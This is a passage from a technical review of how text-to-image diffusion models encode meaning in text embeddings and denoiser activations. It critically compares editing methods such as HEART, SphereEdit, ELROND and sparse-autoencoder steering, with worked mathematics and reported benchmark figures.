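| CLIP-L, pooled vector | SD3.5, FLUX | 0.017 |
| CLIP-G, pooled vector | SD3.5 | 0.057 |
| CLIP-G, token rows | SDXL | 0.080 |
| CLIP-L, token rows | SD1.5, SDXL | 0.127 |
| T5, token rows | FLUX, SD3.5 | 0.221–0.227 |

A sphere describes CLIP's pooled vectors well, its token rows less well and T5's token rows poorly. But nearly constant length is normal in high dimensions, even for vectors that carry no meaning. If vectors are made of 768 independent random numbers from a bell curve, their lengths have a relative spread of about $1/\sqrt{2\times768}=0.026$. The lengths of CLIP-L's token rows vary five times as much.

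Roy and colleagues also looked up the nearest neighbours of words in each encoder's vocabulary. In SDXL's larger encoder, the closest entries to "cat" by angle were "cats", "cat" and "kitten". By ordinary distance they were "emoji" and two meaningless strings, "teamsisd" and "kerswednesday". Other words and encoders, including T5, gave similar results. This suggests that direction carries the meaning, but it fits badly with constant length. The distance between two vectors $a$ and $b$ at an angle $\theta$ is given by

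$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2=\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2-2\,\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert\cos\theta ,$$

so if all lengths were equal, the smallest distance would always go with the smallest angle and the two lists would be the same. "Cat" is also missing from its own list of neighbours by distance, although every vector is at distance zero from itself. The query probably came from a different stage of the encoder than the vocabulary entries, in which case the test reveals little about the rows that reach the denoiser.

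The most direct test multiplied the embeddings by factors from 0.5 to 2, which changes their length but not their direction. In all four models, the images still showed the same subject. The evidence consists of sample images, and details such as how fluffy a cat is may still have changed.

### Concepts as elliptical patches

"Cat" has a different embedding in "small cat", "sleeping cat" and "cartoon cat". Roy and colleagues collected such embeddings for each concept, scaled them to length one and compared three descriptions of the resulting cloud. The best was the Kent distribution, an elliptical patch on a sphere, which gives a unit vector $x$ the density

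$$p(x)\propto\exp\bigl(\kappa\,\mu^{\top}x+\beta\,[(\gamma_1^{\top}x)^2-(\gamma_2^{\top}x)^2]\bigr).$$

The first term is largest at the centre of the patch, $\mu$, and a larger $\kappa$ makes the patch tighter. The vectors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are perpendicular to $\mu$ and to each other. A positive $\beta$ stretches the patch along $\gamma_1$ and narrows it along $\gamma_2$. When $\beta=0$, the patch is round and the distribution is von Mises–Fisher.

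The Kent distribution fit the embeddings better than a single round patch or a mixture of round patches for every concept and encoder, as measured by a score that penalizes extra parameters. The ratio $\beta/\kappa$ averaged 0.12, so the patches are moderately stretched. They are also fairly wide, since the average cosine between a concept's embeddings and their centre ranged from 0.77 to 0.96, or about 40 to 16 degrees.

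These results are good evidence that a concept varies more in some directions than in others, but they are not evidence for a sphere. Scaling every vector to length one puts any data on a sphere, and the study compared only distributions on that sphere's surface, three in all. An ordinary elliptical cloud fitted to the unscaled rows might have done as well.

### Changing a subject

To turn the cat in "a cat on a chair" into a dog, HEART proceeds as follows:

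1. From a small pool of prompts for each animal, estimate the centres of the two patches, $\mu_s$ for "cat" and $\mu_t$ for "dog".
2. Scale the row for "cat" to length one, giving $\tilde h$, and split it into a part along the cat centre and a remainder, $\tilde h=a\mu_s+h_\perp$. The remainder is meant to hold the context.
3. Rotate $\mu_s$ towards $\mu_t$ by a fraction $\lambda$ of the angle $\theta$ between them:

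$$\mu_\lambda=\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\mu_s+\frac{\sin(\lambda\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\mu_t .$$

4. Add the remainder to $a\mu_\lambda$ and restore the row's original length.
5. Make similar changes to the end marker, the padding and the words after "cat", since the encoder spreads information about the cat to those rows too.
6. Use the edited table only after the first 10 to 15% of the denoising steps, when the background has begun to form.

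The rotation formula is called spherical interpolation. At full strength ($\lambda=1$) it returns $\mu_t$, and the new row before rescaling is $\tilde h+a(\mu_t-\mu_s)$. This is the same edit as in the first view, which adds the difference between two averages. The elliptical shape doesn't affect the result, because the edit uses only the centre of each patch, not $\beta$, $\gamma_1$ or $\gamma_2$.

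Roy and colleagues had CLIP classify each edited image as the old subject or the new one. HEART produced the new subject in 62% of cases, with an LPIPS distance of 0.29 from the original. Rewriting the prompt succeeded in 99% but changed the image far more (0.63). SEGA, which adds guidance to the noise estimate, succeeded in 46% and changed the image less (0.17). LEDITS++ reached 95% at 0.28 using inversion, which works out the noise that would regenerate the source picture. With inversion, HEART reached 96% at the same distance, 34 percentage points more than without it.

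### Changing an attribute

For age, HEART takes the centres $\mu_-$ and $\mu_+$ of the embeddings for a young and an old person. It subtracts the first from the second, removes the part of the difference that lies along $\mu_-$ and scales what is left to length one. The result, $d$, points along the surface from young towards old. The edit then moves the person's row through an angle $\lambda$,

$$\hat h=\cos\lambda\;\tilde h+\sin\lambda\;d ,$$

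and restores its length. Later words and the end marker get a weaker version of the same edit.

The comparison used SDXL and 500 image pairs per attribute. In each cell, the first number is the change towards the attribute, measured by CLIP (higher is better), and the second is the LPIPS distance from the original (lower is better).

| Method | Age | Smile | Curly hair | Chubby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
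| Concept Sliders | 2.01 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.41 / 0.11 | 0.46 / 0.12 |
| Learned directions (Baumann and colleagues) | 1.78 / 0.28 | 1.01 / 0.24 | 0.14 / 0.21 | 0.84 / 0.27 |
| Text Sliders | 2.61 / 0.35 | 3.15 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.15 | 1.19 / 0.07 |
| HEART | 2.76 / 0.35 | 2.58 / 0.34 | 0.94 / 0.33 | 1.80 / 0.34 |

HEART made the largest change for three of the four attributes. It needed 32 seconds and no training, whereas the learned directions took more than seven hours. But it also disturbed the picture most for every attribute, though only slightly more for age. Text Sliders, which trains small adapters, added more of a smile with about a third of the disturbance. HEART achieved more change per unit of LPIPS than the learned directions on all four attributes, but such ratios are rough because the table has only one strength per method. The baselines also differ from HEART in many ways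 besides the shape of the path, so we can't tell from the table whether using the sphere helped.

### A sphere of mixing coefficients

Konate, Hamidi and colleagues, in *SphereEdit*, a paper for the WACV 2026 conference, use a sphere in a different place. Their method edits the denoiser's noise estimate and leaves the text embedding unchanged. To add glasses and a moustache to a photograph, it first inverts the photograph to noise. Then, at each denoising step of Stable Diffusion 1.5, it does the following:

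1. Estimate the noise with an empty condition and again with each attribute as the condition. The difference is the attribute's direction, which the method scales to length one, giving $\hat v_k$.
2. Use the cross-attention maps to find the region where each attribute acts.
3. Where two regions overlap, remove from one direction the part that it shares with the other.
4. Add a weighted sum of the directions to the estimate for the empty condition:

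$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)+\sum_k\lambda_k\hat v_k,\qquad(\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\lambda_3)=(\cos\theta,\;\sin\theta\cos\varphi,\;\sin\theta\sin\varphi).$$

The squares of the three weights always add up to one, so the weights are a point on a sphere, and choosing the angles $\theta$ and $\varphi$ divides this fixed total among the attributes. But the edit itself is an ordinary sum, and it starts from the same difference that classifier-free guidance exaggerates. Konate and colleagues rely on earlier papers for the claim that the model's internal space is spherical and don't measure this themselves. They show that reversing the "old" direction makes a face younger and attribute this to opposite points on a sphere, but reversing a straight direction has the same effect.

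Konate and colleagues tested two combinations, glasses with a moustache and eyebrows with lipstick, on 100 photographs of faces. SphereEdit kept the edited images closest to the originals of the five methods, as measured by CLIP and by another vision network, DINO. Its LPIPS was the lowest for eyebrows with lipstick (0.144, against 0.187 for SEGA) and the second lowest for glasses with a moustache (0.192, against 0.180 for the best method). The attention masks may explain much of this similarity to the originals, since without them lipstick also altered the skin tone. The researchers did not compare spherical weights with ordinary ones.

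The paper also describes its default setting, with both angles at 90 degrees, as activating every attribute. In its formula, this setting gives weights of 0, 0 and 1, so only the third attribute would have any effect. Equal weights of 0.58 require $\theta=54.7$ and $\varphi=45$ degrees. The sample images do show combined attributes, so the code may use other values.

### Comparing the straight line with the arc

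The unit vectors $u=(1,0)$ and $v=(0.5,\,0.866)$ are 60 degrees apart. Straight interpolation between them gives $(1-\lambda)u+\lambda v$. At the halfway point this is $(0.75,\,0.433)$, which has length 0.87 and points 30 degrees away from $u$. The midpoint of the arc, $(0.866,\,0.5)$, points in the same direction but has length 1.

| Fraction $\lambda$ | Length on the straight line | Direction on the straight line | Direction on the arc |
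|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0° | 0° |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 13.9° | 15° |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 30° | 30° |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 46.1° | 45° |
| 1 | 1.00 | 60° | 60° |

Restoring the length moves each point on the straight line onto the arc, so the two paths pass through the same directions at different rates. Here they are never more than about 1.1 degrees apart at the same $\lambda$, but the gap grows with the angle between the vectors. For vectors 150 degrees apart, at $\lambda=0.25$ the point on the straight line is 13 degrees from the starting vector, while the point on the arc is 37.5 degrees from it.

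HEART's attribute edit has the same property, because

$$\cos\lambda\;\tilde h+\sin\lambda\;d=\cos\lambda\,\bigl(\tilde h+\tan\lambda\;d\bigr).$$

Restoring the length cancels the factor $\cos\lambda$, so for any angle below 90 degrees the edit is equivalent to adding $d$ at strength $\tan\lambda$ and rescaling. An experiment that compared the two at matched strengths would produce identical images. In the subject edit, the two differ slightly at intermediate strengths, because a straight mixture of the two centres is shorter than the rotated one and so has less weight when HEART adds the remainder back.

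The third view has a problem whether or not length carries meaning. If it doesn't, a straight edit loses nothing by passing through the inside of the sphere. For a 60-degree change, the row never shrinks below 87% of its length, and Roy and colleagues found the same subject even at 50%. If length does matter, rescaling the result of the straight edit is enough to restore it.

Keeping the length constant has a clearer purpose for the starting noise. *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that spherical interpolation of the noise often gives more natural images because it preserves the noise's length. Two independent noise samples are almost perpendicular, so their straight midpoint has only 71% of the usual length, and the denoiser is never trained on such weak noise at the first step. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with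 CLIP Latents* (2022), the DALL-E 2 paper, used spherical interpolation for CLIP's image embeddings as well.

An arc does pass through new directions if its centre is not at zero. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024), on which HEART relies for its thin shell, subtracts a multiple of a mean vector $m$ from two image embeddings $u$ and $v$, interpolates along an arc and adds the same multiple back. The result contains some of $u$, some of $v$ and a negative amount of $m$, which a straight mixture of $u$ and $v$ would not normally include. In the paper's sample images, changing the multiple alters an object but leaves it recognizable as the same one. HEART's sphere is centred on zero, so its edits do not reach these new directions.

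### Other explanations for better edits

If the arc itself adds so little, any improvement must come from other parts of these methods, possibly the pace of interpolation. In *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts*, Deckers, Peters and Potthast (2023) compared spherical interpolation with rescaled straight interpolation, which differs only in pace. They preferred spherical interpolation because its steps are more even, but gave no measurements of the images.

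In *Attention Interpolation for Text-to-Image Diffusion*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) interpolated between pairs of class names in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and scored how evenly the visible change was spread over seven images, with 1 as a perfect score. Choosing better-spaced values of $\lambda$ on the same straight path raised the score from 0.753 to 0.800. The quality of the intermediate images barely changed, with FID (a statistical distance from the images at the two ends, where lower is better) going from 118 to 117. When they also interpolated the attention operations, including those between image positions, the FID fell to 51. So the spacing of $\lambda$ affects how even a transition is, but the large gain in quality came from changing other components.

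The pace of an edit is also easy to fix without a sphere. Ekin and Gandelsman do this for straight edits with a range search. Some straight paths hardly need the fix. For example, *ELROND* (2026) reports a visually smooth change in SDXL along the straight line from "Person" to "Old person".

The choice of which rows to combine also matters. The order of the rows doesn't affect the denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.5, because cross-attention adds up their contributions, so interpolation can pair any row of one prompt with any row of the other. In *Which Way from B to A*, Karris, Flores and colleagues (2025) chose the pairing with the smallest total squared distance and interpolated between paired rows in a straight line. Over 10,000 caption pairs, this gave smoother transitions than the usual order for similar captions, but no reliable improvement for the least similar ones. Each similarity group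 had 1,000 caption pairs, enough for even a small improvement to be statistically reliable. The gain came entirely from the pairing, since the usual order was also interpolated in a straight line. HEART also edits several rows at chosen strengths and delays the edit, and Roy and colleagues report no figures that separate the effects of these choices from the effect of the rotation.

The only other place the paths can differ is at large strengths. In the 60-degree example, continuing the straight line past $v$ brings the direction closer and closer to 120 degrees from $u$ but never beyond it, whereas the arc can go all the way round. It is unknown whether the arc's extra range contains useful images. For straight edits, Ekin and Gandelsman kept doubling the highest strength as long as the image stayed close enough to the original, and they never needed more than three doublings.

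### Whether length carries meaning

Some results contradict the claim that length is unimportant. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, by Yu, Luo and colleagues, takes the prompt "My fluffy bunny doll" and multiplies only the row for "fluffy" by a number $c$. In the paper's sample images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the toy becomes fluffier as $c$ rises. Doing the same to "curly" changes how curly a woman's hair is. Deckers and colleagues also warn that Stable Diffusion produces corrupted images when an embedding's length is outside a certain range, but do not give the range.

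The fluffy toy result and HEART's unchanged cat may be consistent, because the first experiment scaled a single word and the second scaled the whole embedding. In cross-attention, doubling a word's row doubles its score at every image position and also doubles what it contributes at a given attention weight. That weight depends on the scores of all the rows, so the effect of scaling one row depends on whether the others are scaled too.

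Suppose the scores at some position are 1 for "fluffy", 2 for "bunny" and 0 for a third row that stands for everything else. The table shows each word's attention weight multiplied by its relative length.

| Contribution | Original | Only "fluffy" doubled | All rows doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fluffy" | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| "bunny" | 0.67 | 0.47 | 1.73 |

Doubling only the row for "fluffy" almost quadruples the word's contribution, whereas doubling every row leaves that contribution nearly unchanged and strengthens "bunny", which was already dominant. Scaling every row and checking whether the main subject survives could therefore miss the effect of length on a single adjective. Doubling a row can also reduce a word's weight, because a negative score becomes more negative. The same edit can therefore strengthen a word in one part of the image and weaken it in another.

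Roy and colleagues cite *Beyond the Unit Hypersphere* (Feng and Watanabe, 2026) to support the claim that differences in length do not encode differences in meaning. But Feng and Watanabe found that in text retrieval, the length of a document's vector is strongly related to its relevance. Length could similarly act as emphasis in an image prompt. A row's direction would determine which attribute it stands for, and its length would help determine how much of that attribute appears. HEART's edits are compatible with this because they restore each row's original length instead of making all the lengths equal.

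The newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, need a separate test. They use layer normalization to give the text rows a standard spread before each attention operation, which removes most of a change in length. Changing the length should therefore leave their images unchanged, whatever length means to the text encoder, and making "fluffy" longer may have much less effect than it did in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

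## Fourth view: meaning must be read from how the image model responds

On the fourth view, a direction in the embedding stands for "old" or "striped" only if moving the embedding along it makes the denoiser draw something older or more striped. By the same reasoning, if the normalization in FLUX removes a row's length before attention, length cannot affect the picture, even if the text encoder uses it to represent something. Researchers who take this view look for attributes in the denoiser's behaviour and treat the geometry of the text vectors as unreliable evidence.

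*SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) argues that directions in text-embedding space mainly reflect patterns of language and reveal little about the image model's internal structure. The paper makes this claim in its review of earlier work and does not test it.

Results from the first view are mixed on this point. The directions that Baumann and colleagues learned from the denoiser were much cleaner than simple text differences. But Ekin and Gandelsman's text differences slightly outperformed a trained slider, even though the text encoder, T5, learned only from text. Text differences can work because the denoiser learned from captioned images, where common differences between captions usually go with visible differences. Reading the denoiser's response should matter most when a caption difference doesn't go with a visible one.

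### The U-Net's bottleneck

Early work of this kind used the middle layer of the U-Net, where the image grid is smallest. Its activations, known as "h-space", consist in Stable Diffusion 1.5 of 1,280 numbers at each of 64 positions. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNaviDiff*, describe the original editing method, Asyrp, which dates from 2022. At each step, the sampler combines an estimate of the finished image, $P_t$, with a term $D_t$ that puts some of the noise back. Asyrp adds a vector $\Delta h_t$ to the bottleneck only when computing the first:

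$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t(h_t+\Delta h_t)+D_t(h_t).$$

The noise estimate enters the two terms with opposite signs, so changing it in both would partly cancel the edit. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) showed that vector arithmetic also works in the bottleneck, where adding a difference vector can add a smile.

Zeng and colleagues use the same layer to find out what a model associates with a prompt. They record the bottleneck activations for a neutral prompt about a doctor ($h_0$) and for the same prompt with "female" or "male" added ($h_f$ and $h_m$). An add-on that lets the model predict the finished image in one step makes the activations more stable. The measure is

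$$\Delta=d(h_f,h_0)-d(h_m,h_0),$$

where $d$ is one minus the cosine. A positive value means that the neutral prompt is closer to the male version. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, $\Delta$ was almost zero for teachers, and 58% of the images from neutral prompts showed women. For pilots it was 0.047, and fewer than 2% did. The match is imperfect, because doctors had a higher $\Delta$ than chefs (0.017 against 0.014), yet 45% of the doctors were women and only 12% of the chefs.

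Bottleneck activations therefore predict fairly well what the model will draw. Zeng and colleagues did not compute the same distances between text vectors, so it is unknown whether the bottleneck predicts this better than the text embedding does. Their grouping of about 25,000 food photograph captions by bottleneck activations is more suggestive. The only feature shared within one group was square plates, and within another it was rectangular plates. A text encoder seems unlikely to group food captions by plate shape.

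Researchers still use h-space. According to *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), the activations for different artists form clusters that stay separate throughout denoising. But Sun and colleagues point out that h-space has no ready-made coordinates for attributes, so Asyrp has to train a separate network for each edit. Adding a vector also changes the length of the activations, which can cause visible artifacts. The approach needs a U-Net, so it cannot be applied directly to transformers such as FLUX.

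### Directions from pairs of images

*ELROND*, a method by Paweł Skierś and colleagues, returns to the text embedding but takes its directions from differences between images. The prompt "A picture of a cat" gives many different cats, depending on the noise. ELROND calculates how the row for "cat" would have to change to move the denoiser's output from one of these cats towards another:

1. Generate 10,000 images from the prompt and pick two of them, $i$ and $j$.
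2. Add noise to the compressed version of the first, $z_0^{(i)}$, to get $z_t$.
3. Use the denoiser to estimate the clean image, where $e$ is the row for "cat" and all other rows stay fixed:

$$f_t(e)=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,e)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

4. Measure how far this estimate is from the second image, $\mathcal L(e)=\lVert f_t(e)-z_0^{(j)}\rVert^2$.
5. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the row:

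$$g=\nabla_e\mathcal L=2J^{\top}\bigl(f_t(e)-z_0^{(j)}\bigr).$$

$J$ is the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the estimated image changes when each number in the row rises slightly. Each entry of $g$ compares the difference between the images with the visual effect of one number in the row. A small step against $g$ makes the estimate more like the second image.

On large models, Skierś and colleagues compute gradients only at the noisiest step, partly to save computing time and partly because the gradients are largest there. Almost nothing of the first image is left at that step, so the denoiser's estimate should be close to an average picture of a cat. The gradient then mainly reflects how the second cat differs from that average, and the choice of the first cat hardly matters.

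The loss compares the images position by position, so two similar cats in different places count as very different. This mattered little in practice, since aligning the cats before comparing them gave no improvement and two losses that ignore position did worse.

### Why unused coordinates drop out

Suppose the row has only two numbers, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the image also has two. The denoiser's estimate is $f=(3e_1,\,e_1)$, so $e_2$ has no effect. If $(\delta_1,\delta_2)$ is the difference between the estimate and the second image, then

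$$J=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad g=2J^{\top}\begin{pmatrix}\delta_1\\ \delta_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2(3\delta_1+\delta_2)\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second entry is zero for every pair of images. If $e_2$ recorded whether a caption was formal or casual, a dictionary trained on text embeddings could learn a feature for that distinction, but the distinction would never appear in ELROND's gradients.

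The first entry can be zero as well. A difference of $(1,-3)$ gives $3-3=0$, because changing $e_1$ moves the image only along $(3,1)$, which is perpendicular to that difference. So the method also filters out image differences that the row cannot produce. In a real network, nearly every coordinate has some effect, so coordinates with little effect give small entries instead of exact zeros.

A single gradient mixes everything that distinguishes one cat from another, such as breed, pose and lighting. To separate these, ELROND collects 10,000 gradients per concept and splits them using one of two methods. The first, principal component analysis (PCA), finds perpendicular directions along which the gradients vary most. For five concepts in SDXL-DMD, a faster version of Stable Diffusion XL, PCA kept between 65 and 95 directions of a possible 2,048. The second, a top-k sparse autoencoder trained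 on the gradients, used between 1,425 and 1,880 of its 2,048 features. ELROND can then add either kind of direction to the row at a chosen strength.

The two counts differ by a factor of about twenty, and the second also depends on the size of the dictionary. For "monster", 9,228 entries were in use in a dictionary of 65,536, compared with 1,497 in a dictionary of 2,048. The gradients may well define a particular region of the embedding space, but they do not provide a definite list of attributes.

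### A test with known attributes

Nobody knows the correct embedding directions for "cat", so Skierś and colleagues first trained a small diffusion model on pictures of simple shapes. Squares varied only in colour, which takes three numbers to describe. Triangles varied in colour and size, and circles in colour, size and position. A linear map turned these settings into an embedding of 64 numbers, so the researchers knew exactly which directions ought to matter. They used a separate method to estimate how many dimensions the gradients occupied, then used PCA to find a subspace with that many dimensions.

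If $P$ and $\hat P$ project onto the true and recovered subspaces, and $v_j$ and $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span them, the scores are

$$\text{recall}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert\hat P v_j\rVert^2,\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert P u_i\rVert^2,$$

with $n$ true and $m$ recovered dimensions. Recall is the share of the true subspace that the method found, and precision is the share of what it found that is true.

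| Shape | True dimensions | Estimated dimensions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 3 | 3 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Triangle | 4 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Circle | 6 | 8 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

These are strong results, since a random eight-dimensional subspace of the 64 dimensions would have an average recall of only 0.125. The low precision for the circle comes entirely from the two extra dimensions ($0.97\times6/8\approx0.73$). Moving the embedding along the extra directions changed the pixels six to nine times as much as moving it equally far along random ones. The extra directions are therefore not estimation errors, because the denoiser responds to them, although they correspond to no attribute in the training data.

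That is possible because the training embeddings covered only nine of the 64 dimensions, and training did not determine how the model should respond in the others. Text embeddings of real prompts also leave most of their space empty. A denoiser's response to an unusual embedding may therefore be strong but meaningless, which is a problem for any method that infers meaning from responses alone.

The scores also don't measure whether individual directions are correct. Suppose the true directions are "redder" and "larger". A method that returned "redder and larger" and "redder and smaller" would get perfect recall and precision because its directions span the same plane, yet neither direction would change one attribute alone.

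Another test used 100 pairs of circles to check whether a gradient reflects the attributes that differ within a pair. For each attribute, it measured how well the gradient's alignment with the true direction correlated with the actual difference. The correlations ranged from 0.37 for green to 0.74 for horizontal position. The gradients contain information about every attribute, but it is mixed and noisy.

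### Discovered directions against random ones

For the large model, Skierś and colleagues compared discovered directions with random vectors of the same length, generating 2,000 pairs of images per concept. The average DreamSim distance between the original and the changed image was 0.07 to 0.10 for random vectors and 0.22 to 0.29 for discovered directions. For "cat", the averages were 0.068 and 0.230. The subspace is also stable. Repeating the analysis on two separate sets of images, each with its own noise, gave subspaces that were about 93% the same.

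The gap is large, but a random vector is a weak baseline in 2,048 dimensions. On average, only $k/2048$ of its squared length lies in a given $k$-dimensional subspace. For the 77 directions that PCA kept for "cat", that is 3.8% of the squared length, or about a fifth of the length. The rest lies in directions with little effect. The control therefore shows that the denoiser is much more sensitive to some embedding directions than to others, and that ELROND finds the sensitive ones.

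A comparison with random vectors does not show that each discovered direction has one meaning. If one direction lengthened a cat's fur and another made the cat older, their sum and their difference would each mix the two attributes. Rescaled to the same length, both mixtures would probably still beat a random vector by a similar margin. A stricter control would test whether people can name the discovered directions more reliably than random mixtures of them.

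Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, rated the changes in 300 pairs of images per method on a scale from 1 to 5. SliderSpace, in the last row, trains its sliders to follow directions it finds in CLIP's embeddings of generated images.

| Method | Target attribute | Composition | Background | Style | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELROND, PCA | 4.76 | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 1.27 |
| ELROND, sparse autoencoder | 4.79 | 1.62 | 1.61 | 1.52 | 1.10 |
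| SliderSpace | 4.67 | 1.68 | 1.65 | 1.55 | 1.25 |

These ratings are good evidence that the edits mainly change the cat rather than its surroundings. But the test was meant to separate changes in the concept from changes in the rest of the picture, so an edit that changed a cat's breed, age and colour together could still score high for the target and low for everything else. SliderSpace scored nearly as well, so low off-target change is not unique to directions from the denoiser.

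Skierś and colleagues object to SliderSpace's reliance on CLIP because CLIP may organize images differently from the diffusion model. They made 700 straight-line interpolations between pairs of prompts and found that the resulting images followed paths in CLIP's space that were far from straight. The average cosine between consecutive steps was −0.47. Points scattered at random would give about −0.5, so the measurement may reflect small, irregular jumps between images more than a curved but orderly path.

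The method has other limits. Some directions have no clear interpretation. A few produce chaotic textures, and others have almost no visible effect, although the derivation is supposed to exclude them. This may be because a direction can affect the estimate at one noisy step without affecting the finished image. At high strengths, editing one subject can change another in the same picture. Each concept also requires thousands of images and thousands of backward passes through the denoiser.

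### Inside cross-attention

Bae and colleagues avoid gradients by taking apart the weights that turn text into visual features. In each attention head, the value path is one matrix, $W_{OV}=W_VW_O$. They split it by singular value decomposition:

$$W_{OV}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each component responds to one text direction $u_i$, turns it into one visual direction $v_i$ and multiplies it by a strength $\sigma_i$. To find the components for Van Gogh's style, Bae and colleagues average the token embeddings of "a mountain" and of "a mountain in Van Gogh style". With $\bar c_0$ and $\bar c_1$ for these averages, component $i$ contributes

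$$\sigma_i\,\langle\bar c_1-\bar c_0,\;u_i\rangle .$$

A large difference in the text may therefore have little effect. If the two prompts differ by 5 along a direction with strength 0.1, the contribution is 0.5. A difference of 1 along a direction with strength 2 contributes 2, four times as much.

They rank the components of all heads by the size of this contribution and treat the highest-ranked as the concept's components. Setting $\sigma_i$ to zero for these components removes the concept. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, removing the top 15 to 20% was enough to eliminate a concept from the sample images and left the rest of the scene mostly unchanged. Removing more than 30% could damage the whole image.

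The reverse experiment kept only the concept's components and removed all others. For art styles, this produced images with the artist's patterns but no scene, and for neon light, it left glowing outlines. The components for nudity, however, produced complete human figures in context, so not every concept separates from its content as a style does.

Different concepts had fairly few components in common, but Van Gogh and Monet shared some. Within a single head, the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso each had a different pattern of strong and weak components, and the important ones were not always those with the largest $\sigma_i$. A style apparently combines many components, some of which are also used in other styles.

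The removal results are causal evidence, and removal also works on prompts designed to defeat safety measures. On one set of such prompts, removing 20% of the components for nudity cut the share of images in which a detector found nudity from 70% to 19%. Of the other methods compared, only a strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the model during generation, did better on that set.

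A fifth of all components is still a lot, though, and the paper includes no test that removes the same number at random. The scene survived, which suggests that the choice of components mattered. The selection also reflects the denoiser's response only in part, because it uses the weights of the value path but not the attention weights, later layers, or any images.

### Sparse features inside the denoiser

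A sparse autoencoder trained on the denoiser's activations gives features of what the image model is computing at each position, not of the text it receives. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained one for each of four blocks in SDXL Turbo that take in the text. Each learned from the changes that its block made to the image representation for 1.5 million prompts, or 384 million vectors. To edit an image, they add a feature's direction $f$ to the block's output at chosen positions:

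$$\Delta D'_{ij}=\Delta D_{ij}+A_{ij}\,f ,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the strength at position $(i,j)$. An edit to a text row has no such direct control over where it acts.

The most direct evidence that these features have visual content comes from a test with an empty prompt. EPFL's *Unboxing SDXL Turbo* turned off every feature except one. Features from one early block produced recognizable images, and those from a late block produced textures. The text contributed nothing specific, so the content must have come from the feature and the denoiser.

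A larger test used pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny", and generated both images from the same noise. Surkov and colleagues transferred features from the pig's region to the bunny's and got an animal with traits of both. The late block was best at changing colour, background and style, while another block was best at adding, removing or changing objects. Sparse features allowed finer transfers than individual neurons or whole activation vectors.

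The same features also worked in the ordinary version of Stable Diffusion XL, but classifier-free guidance caused a complication there. If a feature shifts the noise estimate by $\delta$ both with and without the prompt, the difference between the two estimates stays the same and guidance does not amplify the edit. The guided estimate then shifts by only $\delta$. Surkov and colleagues therefore add the feature in the run with the prompt and subtract it in the run without. To a first approximation, this gives

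$$-\delta+s\,[\delta-(-\delta)]=(2s-1)\,\delta ,$$

which is $14\delta$ at a guidance scale of 7.5.

Features in FLUX are harder to obtain and to use. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 99% of the features never became active when the activations were not rescaled first, because a few dimensions accounted for most of the variation. Rescaling reduced the inactive share to less than 30%.

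Steering then worked only when the prompt was already related to the feature. A feature for anime style changed the picture for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". This limits the fourth view, because a feature's effect depends on what the earlier layers have already produced. Shabalin and colleagues still prefer to look for features in the denoiser rather than the text encoder, because they think the text encoder's features are less likely to be concepts that the image model uses.

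Xu and colleagues tested this approach on a larger scale in September 2026, with 150 sparse autoencoders for two fast diffusion transformers. They found that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still be of little use. One explained 99.97% of the variation with 1.5% of its features active, but only 0.5% of its sampled features responded to enough different images to show what they represented.

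To find a feature for a red dress, Xu and colleagues collect the 64 image patches that activate each feature most strongly and average their vectors from SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP. They compare each average with SigLIP 2's vector for "red dress" minus its vector for "dress". The edit adds the best-matching feature's direction within the outline of the dress. The benchmark has 1,000 such cases. As a reference, they generate an image from a prompt that describes the change and use the full difference between the two images' activations.

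With the best dictionaries, one feature achieved 78 to 86% of the reference's gain, depending on the model. That is impressive for a single direction, but the test was lenient because SigLIP 2 was used both to choose the feature and to measure the result, and the comparison used the highest-scoring strength in each case.

The single feature was not consistently cleaner either. In SANA-Sprint, the best dictionary's edits had an LPIPS distance of 0.166 outside the target region, against 0.147 for the reference, even though they achieved less inside it. In the other fast model, Nitro, the feature disturbed the surroundings slightly less than the reference (0.054 against 0.060). Patches that activate a feature show what it detects, but its direction may also add something else to the image.

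### Text and image together in joint attention

Joint attention makes it even harder to find meaning in the text embedding alone, because each block rewrites the text rows with information from the image. Shuai and colleagues conclude that neither the text nor the image representation holds enough information for precise editing. When they added noise to a photograph and reconstructed it with a prompt that didn't mention glasses or ethnicity, both varied randomly in the results. Changing only the text did not put a purple coat on a person who wasn't wearing one. The coat appeared when they also mixed the noisy photograph with a noisy picture of someone in a purple coat.

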